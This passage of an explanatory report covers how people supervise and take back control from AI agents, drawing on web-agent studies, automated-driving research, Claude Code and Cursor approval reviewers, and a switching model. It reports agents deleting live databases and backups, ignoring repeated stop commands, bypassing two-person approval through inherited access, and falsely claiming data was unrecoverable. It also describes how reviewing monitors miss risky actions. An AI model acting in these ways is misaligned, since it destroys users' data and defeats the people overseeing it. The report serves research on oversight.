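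Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether simulated supervisors that follow the progress rule could replace people when researchers compare algorithms. Ranking the six algorithms by final success gave the same order with simulated supervisors as with the four real ones, which would happen by chance once in 720 times if all orders were equally likely. But swapping two adjacent algorithms would have lowered the correlation only from 1.0 to 0.94, so the test can hardly distinguish a very good model from a perfect one. Two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, and two others had failed with real supervisors, which makes their relative order less meaningful. The rule's many false alarms also suggest that a simulated supervisor can rank algorithms correctly while stepping in at the wrong moments.

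### How people supervised web agents

People who use web agents have goals of their own, whereas everyone in the robot study wanted the robot to complete the same task. Guo and colleagues asked 20 people aged 20 to 30 to complete ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing with an agent in their browser. The agent showed each action before carrying it out, and the user could pause it or take over at any time. The study produced 400 records of completed sessions. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the records may leave out some of the worst failures.

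Guo and colleagues measured each person's behaviour in four ways:

- how many takeovers there were for each action in the session;
- how many actions the person took for each one by the agent;
- how far through the session the person's actions came, on average;
- how often the agent acted again after a takeover, which is a return in the terms used here.

Suppose a session has ten actions, and the user takes the fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth. She took over twice in ten actions, a frequency of 0.2. She took four actions to the agent's six, a ratio of 0.67. On average, her actions came 70 per cent of the way through the session. The agent resumed after one of her two takeovers, so the return rate is 50 per cent.

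The participants explained their takeovers after each task. Many corrected the agent's errors, such as applying a filter too early or repeating a useless click. Others stepped in because the agent ignored a condition they had given, such as a price limit, or because they had left one out. For example, some realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choose another. Some took over to help with a captcha or an awkward menu. A few stopped the agent before it did anything wrong, because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

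Only some of these takeovers reveal a goal that the agent did not know. The toothpaste takeover does, but the user who solves a captcha has the same goal as the agent. If the agent concluded that she dislikes the website, it would do worse than if it had learned nothing.

Guo and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the 20 participants into four groups, a number they chose in advance. Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves. Hands-on users stepped in often and swapped control back and forth with the agent. Collaborative users made short, early corrections and nearly always let the agent resume. Hands-off users made no takeovers in the data the researchers prepared for model training. With so few participants, the boundaries between the groups are uncertain.

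How an agent should interpret silence depends on the person. Suppose a hands-off owner takes over 2 per cent of the time when a thread matters and 0.5 per cent when it doesn't. If the agent starts with a 10 per cent probability that a thread matters, her silence lowers it only to about 9.9 per cent. A coding agent faces a similar problem with a user who approves every request out of habit. An agent that used one model of silence for everybody would learn most about the goals of people who watch closely and misread those who don't.

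Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict takeovers from the session history, the current page and the agent's next action. The best model was right at 85.3 per cent of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting that the user would do nothing. It was more useful than that baseline because it correctly predicted about 8 of the 37 takeover steps in the test data, with about as many false alarms. Guo and colleagues report a gain of over 60 percentage points, but this is relative to the same models before training, which did much worse than the baseline.

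Even this modest ability seemed to help users. A second version of the agent asked the user to step in only when it predicted that she would want to. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original group had rated the first version. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the first version, and people weren't randomly assigned to versions, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and a user can be satisfied with an agent that asks at the right times even if it has misunderstood her goals.

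### Error, preference, distrust and habit

A person may take over because the agent made an error, because she wants something different, because she doesn't trust it, or because she always takes over at that point. To tell these explanations apart, the agent needs an observation that is more likely under one than under another. One such observation is whether she goes on to do exactly what the agent had planned. The percentages below are invented for illustration:

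| Explanation | Probability after the takeover | Chance that she does what the agent planned | Probability if she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 50% | 5% | 12% |
| Different preference | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Distrust | 20% | 60% | 56% |
| Habit | 10% | 60% | 28% |

The observation makes distrust and habit much more likely than error and preference. But distrust is still twice as likely as habit, because both predict the observation equally well.

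Of the possible reasons for a takeover, error by the agent is the easiest to detect when the goal is known. In the robot study, the researchers had fixed the goal and could measure progress towards it, so lost progress before a takeover suggested that the robot was failing. An email agent that is wrong about its owner's goals cannot detect its error this way, because by its own measure it is making good progress through her archive when she stops it.

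The evidence for different preferences comes mainly from studies that ruled out other explanations or asked people directly. Chen and colleagues told their supervisors what to prefer, and the web users gave their own reasons afterwards. When an agent has neither assigned preferences nor stated reasons to go on, the best sign is a consistent pattern, such as an owner who takes over every thread about money, whoever sent it. To detect that pattern, the agent has to see threads that vary in both topic and sender.

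None of these studies separates distrust from habit. The web users' fear of permanent mistakes is a form of distrust, but the researchers know about it only because the users mentioned it. Someone who usually finishes tasks herself may doubt the agent or may just like to do the last step. Researchers could test this by showing people a long record of the agent's good performance on the same kind of task. If they did, takeovers due to distrust should become rarer, while habitual ones should continue. The drop in takeovers in the robot experiments doesn't show whether distrust fell, because the robots were also making fewer errors.

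An email agent can distinguish between some of the explanations for a takeover by asking its owner. When she restores a thread, it could offer her two buttons: "wrong thread", which would correct only that decision, and "keep mail like this", which would change what the agent believes about her goals.

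## Whether people can take back control in time and use it well

An agent can learn from a takeover only if the person succeeds in taking control, and a handback helps her only if she can then act well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder both to take control and to use it well. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies just as well to cars and software agents.

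### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. Bainbridge pointed out that this puts the supposedly unreliable person in charge at the hardest moments. The rest of the time, the person has to monitor a system that rarely requires intervention.

Skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a year watching a machine may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and she needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

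Watching the system does not keep the operator ready either. Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic system may also compensate for a fault, hiding it from her until the system can no longer compensate and the problem is already out of control. And if designers gave decisions to a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than she can, she cannot check those decisions in real time.

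Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and that their successors will not have those skills.

### Taking back the wheel

Research on automated driving has quantified parts of this argument. In conditional automation, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but she must resume driving when the car signals her to. Researchers call this signal a takeover request. In this report's terms, it starts a handback.

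In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded more slowly when they had a phone or tablet in their hands and when the situation was less urgent. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

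Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in their own time, with no emergency. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds, so a warning that suits the average driver can be far too short for some.

Drivers who take back control quickly may still drive poorly. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning, those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver may therefore have her hands on the wheel within three seconds and still not be steering steadily half a minute later.

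*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car. Suppose a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and replies, "I'm ready." She may have understood which lane is open, or she may only be doing what the car asked. The car could ask her which lane is open, but answering would take time and attention she needs for the manoeuvre.

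Drivers can become less attentive after long experience with a system that works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot required him to supervise it constantly. It was on for 37 of the 41 minutes of his last trip, and during that time his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the highway.

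International rules for automated lane keeping specify what the car must do if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate within a motorway lane. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it must ask the driver to take over and intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must switch on its hazard lights and stop, normally without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. Except after a severe fault, it must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop.

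At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop at that braking rate, so the system has to detect well in advance that it will need the driver. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, because the driver would have no time to react after a handback. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers to take control, but not for the slowest, and it is much less than Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily. The rules protect drivers who need longer by making the car responsible for handling emergencies and for stopping if the driver doesn't take over.

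### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, and others from agents that customers built. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it acts, but users can set it to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

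Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: new users check each action before it runs and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, in effect moving from step-by-step approval to human gating. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more reserved, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

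The data fit either reading. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more input, and some may have switched on automatic approval because they disliked the default. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. Above all, the number of interruptions does not show whether people stopped the right actions or stopped them in time.

The agent also paused by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of these pauses, it offered a choice between approaches. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Only 5 per cent of interruptions came from a change in what the user wanted. The agent would learn little about the person's goals from most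 of these interruptions, as with many of the web users' takeovers described earlier. Anthropic adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

In the agents that customers had built, people had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was soon back in the conversation. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the last months of 2025. A user who returns to 45 minutes of unfamiliar work is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator answering an alarm.

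The findings come from one company's models, and mostly from programming, where people can test the result before they use it. Anthropic expects people to loosen their supervision more slowly, or in a different way, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### When a program gives the approval

Someone who has to approve every action soon stops reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of them. Auto mode replaces most requests with a review by a second model. Reading files needs no review, and neither does editing them within the project, since users can check and reverse the edits later. For riskier actions, the second model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve.

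The review has two stages. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about what the first flagged. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and hands control to the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the review blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. In such cases,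 a handback could have settled what the user wanted.

How much harm a 17 per cent miss rate allows depends on how often the agent oversteps. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, 10 of which its user did not want. The review would stop about eight of those and let two through, and it would also block about 40 harmless actions. The miss rate also varies with the kind of request. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test, using instructions that varied in how specific they were, in which the reviewing model missed about 70 per cent of the risky actions that reached it. Including the risky actions that never reached the model, 81 per cent got through.

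Human reviewers can do much worse than the 17 per cent suggests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a test published by Anthropic in which a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval request once per session. Only 13.6 per cent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. According to Hyrax, the share of dangerous commands that people refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's point about attention thus applies even within a single session. In the earlier calculation of when asking is worthwhile, the gain from asking the owner would fall from 1.0 to about 0.14 if she missed 86 per cent of harmful deletions, even if she never refused a harmless one.

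Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests, but he wants more independent evidence that it can resist attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 such attacks succeeded in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. But he doubts that any reviewer could catch an apparently routine instruction to download a malicious package.

The programming tool Cursor has a similar system. Its reviewing model can open files before it decides, because whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that only about 7 per cent of chats are ever interrupted.

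These systems handle the easy approvals and leave people the cases that two programs could not resolve. Bainbridge described a similar pattern in earlier automation. After three blocked attempts, the user has to judge an action she has not been following, in a session she may have stopped watching. However, she may read one request a day more carefully than the fifty-first in an hour.

### When control does not come back

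Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by what went wrong between the person and the system. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these 60, the agent led the work and the person did not take part in each step. In a second group of 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or bring in a human did not restore control. In a third group, also of 42, those affected could not undo the harm or get a proper remedy. Some incidents fall into more than one group. The databases record what became public, so we cannot tell from these counts how common such failures are.

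A coding agent running in Cursor was working on a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with all its backups on the same storage. The access token it used was meant for managing web domains but also let it delete live data. The deletion took about nine seconds. By comparison, a driver using an automated lane-keeping system normally gets at least ten seconds' warning before the car begins to stop.

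Yue's email agent was slower, but it ignored her repeated commands to stop and had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she shut it down. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a fault-management program kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Even stopping the program would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

Approval rules can also fail. Amazon's cloud business required two people to approve changes to live systems. When an engineer gave Amazon's Kiro agent a bug to fix, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

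Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a conversation is just another instruction for the agent to weigh against the others. The controls that worked usually came from outside the conversation. In one case, police entered a German man's flat to unplug a speaker that was playing loud music at 2 a.m. Such cases support Carey's recommendation of a separate stop module.

### What a usable handback needs

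Nobody can reliably notice, understand and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, however good the stop button is, so the system has to delay the action long enough for a person to respond. This is easier for software than for cars, because most software tasks can wait. If the email agent held every permanent deletion in a queue for a day, its owner could check the queue before anything was deleted.

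The agent also needs a safe state to wait in. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so the lane-keeping rules treat it as a last resort. An email agent can usually wait safely for its owner to answer, but not when it is halfway through moving an archive. It should copy the messages and check the copy before deleting the originals, so that a pause at any point leaves at least one complete set. Any programs it has started must also pause.

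A person who takes over needs a record of what the agent has done, what is still under way and what it was about to do. Wang and colleagues describe someone who asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Feng and colleagues warn that too little detail in the record hides problems and too much overwhelms the user. They also note that an agent's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.

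An agent's own report can be false. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database in July 2025 and then wrongly said that nobody could recover it. The record of an agent's actions should therefore come from the system that carries them out, and it should be quick to check. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works on collaboration between people and AI, reports that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking take little effort compared with doing the task. A list of twelve deleted threads, each with its sender and a "restore" button, would probably help the email owner more than a paragraph of reasons.

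Finally, she needs to be able to undo what the agent did. Designers have to make this possible before the agent acts, because some actions destroy the means of reversing them. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. An agent that can't delete backups or empty the bin would leave its user a way to recover deleted files. But no such limit can protect everyone. While testing a booking system, one agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore her place.

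Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. If agents could reliably identify these actions and had to ask before each one, people would receive about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough to read. This rule is close to the view that an agent should hand over control before making a mistake nobody can undo. However, the estimate came from Claude's own classifications, and an agent that misjudges what its access token allows will not recognise that it should ask.

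### When a supervisor should take control

Asking a person only about irreversible actions would miss an agent that is gradually going wrong. The model by Yan and colleagues treats supervision as an ongoing choice between two ways of running a project. In one, a person makes the decisions with suggestions from an AI and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. In the other, the agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard. The problem is to decide when to switch in either direction.

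Its main assumption is that errors cluster. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then leads it to another wrong diagnosis. The model represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. With a single type of error, the rate is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1 - e)\sum_{t_i < t}\phi(t - t_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline error rate, $t_i$ is the time of each past error, and $\phi$ is the extra risk each past error adds, which fades with time. Checking effort $e$ runs from 0 to 1 and reduces only the extra risk. The full model has two types of error, false claims about the project and invalid actions, and each type can make the other more likely.

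Suppose an email agent has a base rate of 0.5 errors an hour, and each error raises the rate by 1.5 an hour at first, an effect that halves every 20 minutes. Right after two errors 20 minutes apart, the rate is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.75 an hour. After an hour without further errors, it falls to about 0.8. If nobody checks, each error from the base rate starts a cluster that averages about 3.6 errors, including the first. With $e$ at 0.5, the average cluster is about 1.6. Checking right after an error is therefore more useful than the same effort during a quiet spell.

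The supervisor in the model chooses a switching rate $\nu$ instead of an exact moment. The average wait for a switch is $1/\nu$, and the chance of one within a time $h$ is $1 - e^{-\nu h}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. At a rate of 12 an hour, the average wait is five minutes, and the chance of a switch within one minute is 18 per cent. The model describes how to divide an afternoon's work between a person and an agent, and Yan and colleagues accept that it can't serve as an emergency stop.

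Who should have control depends on the demands on the person's time, the effort of checking, the disruption from each switch and the harm from unstable progress. After a run of errors, the extra risk can justify the time and effort of human control. The person may need to keep checking even when the project looks healthy again, because more errors remain likely. Once the effect of the old errors has faded, control can return to the agent. When switching is very disruptive, control changes hands less often in either direction.

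Yan and colleagues used logged sessions to test whether past errors help predict later ones. They fitted their model to records of coding agents from five software projects and tested it on 78 other sessions containing 52 errors. They also analysed 950 agent runs on a set of test tasks. In both cases, a model that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than a similar model that did not. But the coding sessions were a selected sample, and the error labels were provisional.

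The logs don't show that checking breaks up clusters or that a takeover improves the result. Evidence for the switching policy comes entirely from a simulator in which checking has that effect by assumption. A program learned when to switch by trial and error, and Yan and colleagues compared it with fixed arrangements. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
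|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | |
| Person always in control | | −96.0 |
| Approximate best, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The learned policy closed about 93 per cent of the gap between never switching and the approximate best result when the agent started in control, and about 75 per cent when the person did. When the policy that started with the person had no information about the timing of past errors, it did worse than leaving the person in control throughout, so badly timed switches can be worse than no switches.

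The right amount of supervision varied greatly with the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person was in control for 0.9 per cent of the time if past errors had half their normal effect, 46.4 per cent if they had their normal effect, and 73.6 per cent if they had one and a half times their normal effect. A designer would have to measure how strongly a particular agent's errors cluster before using such a policy.

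The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error immediately, whereas Bainbridge's operators might not see a fault until it was out of control. It assumes too that the human controller is just as capable after a long spell of automation as after a short one. A model in which her skill and awareness faded would probably call her in earlier, or regularly give her some of the work to keep her in practice.

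### Whether better interfaces answer Bainbridge

Better interfaces can solve much of the timing problem. An operator who can pause a process and undo its last hour does not need to react within seconds. Designers can also choose better what to ask people to approve. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of plans. They seem to read plans with some care, perhaps because a plan comes before the work and they can see its purpose.

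But an undo button helps only if somebody notices the mistake. Wang and colleagues describe how Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Over 170 applications went live with the fault. Anyone could have corrected the code, but someone first had to read and understand it. Robots that call for help raise the same problem, because they free people to do other things, which gives them less reason to follow the task.

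Adding a person does not reliably improve decisions either. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. An agent that handed over only well-chosen cases might do better. To choose them, it would have to judge how likely the person is to be wrong, but only 10 of the 50 works in the review modelled uncertainty about the person.

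Bainbridge's problem is also more serious when the agent hands over because it can't do the task than when it lacks information about what the person wants. The skill to do the task fades while the agent does the work, but a person's knowledge of her own affairs fades much less. The email owner knows whether she is in dispute with her landlord even if she hasn't sorted her mail for a year. She needs a clear question, the relevant messages and time to answer. A programmer who has to repair a live database she has never worked on needs much more, and no interface can give it to her on the spot.

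In such cases, interfaces reduce the problem but don't solve it. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users isn't evidence against this, since many of them presumably learned to program before they had an agent to do it for them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. A software team could likewise keep some repairs for people and rehearse restoring its database without the agent. Both would take up working hours that the agent was supposed to save.
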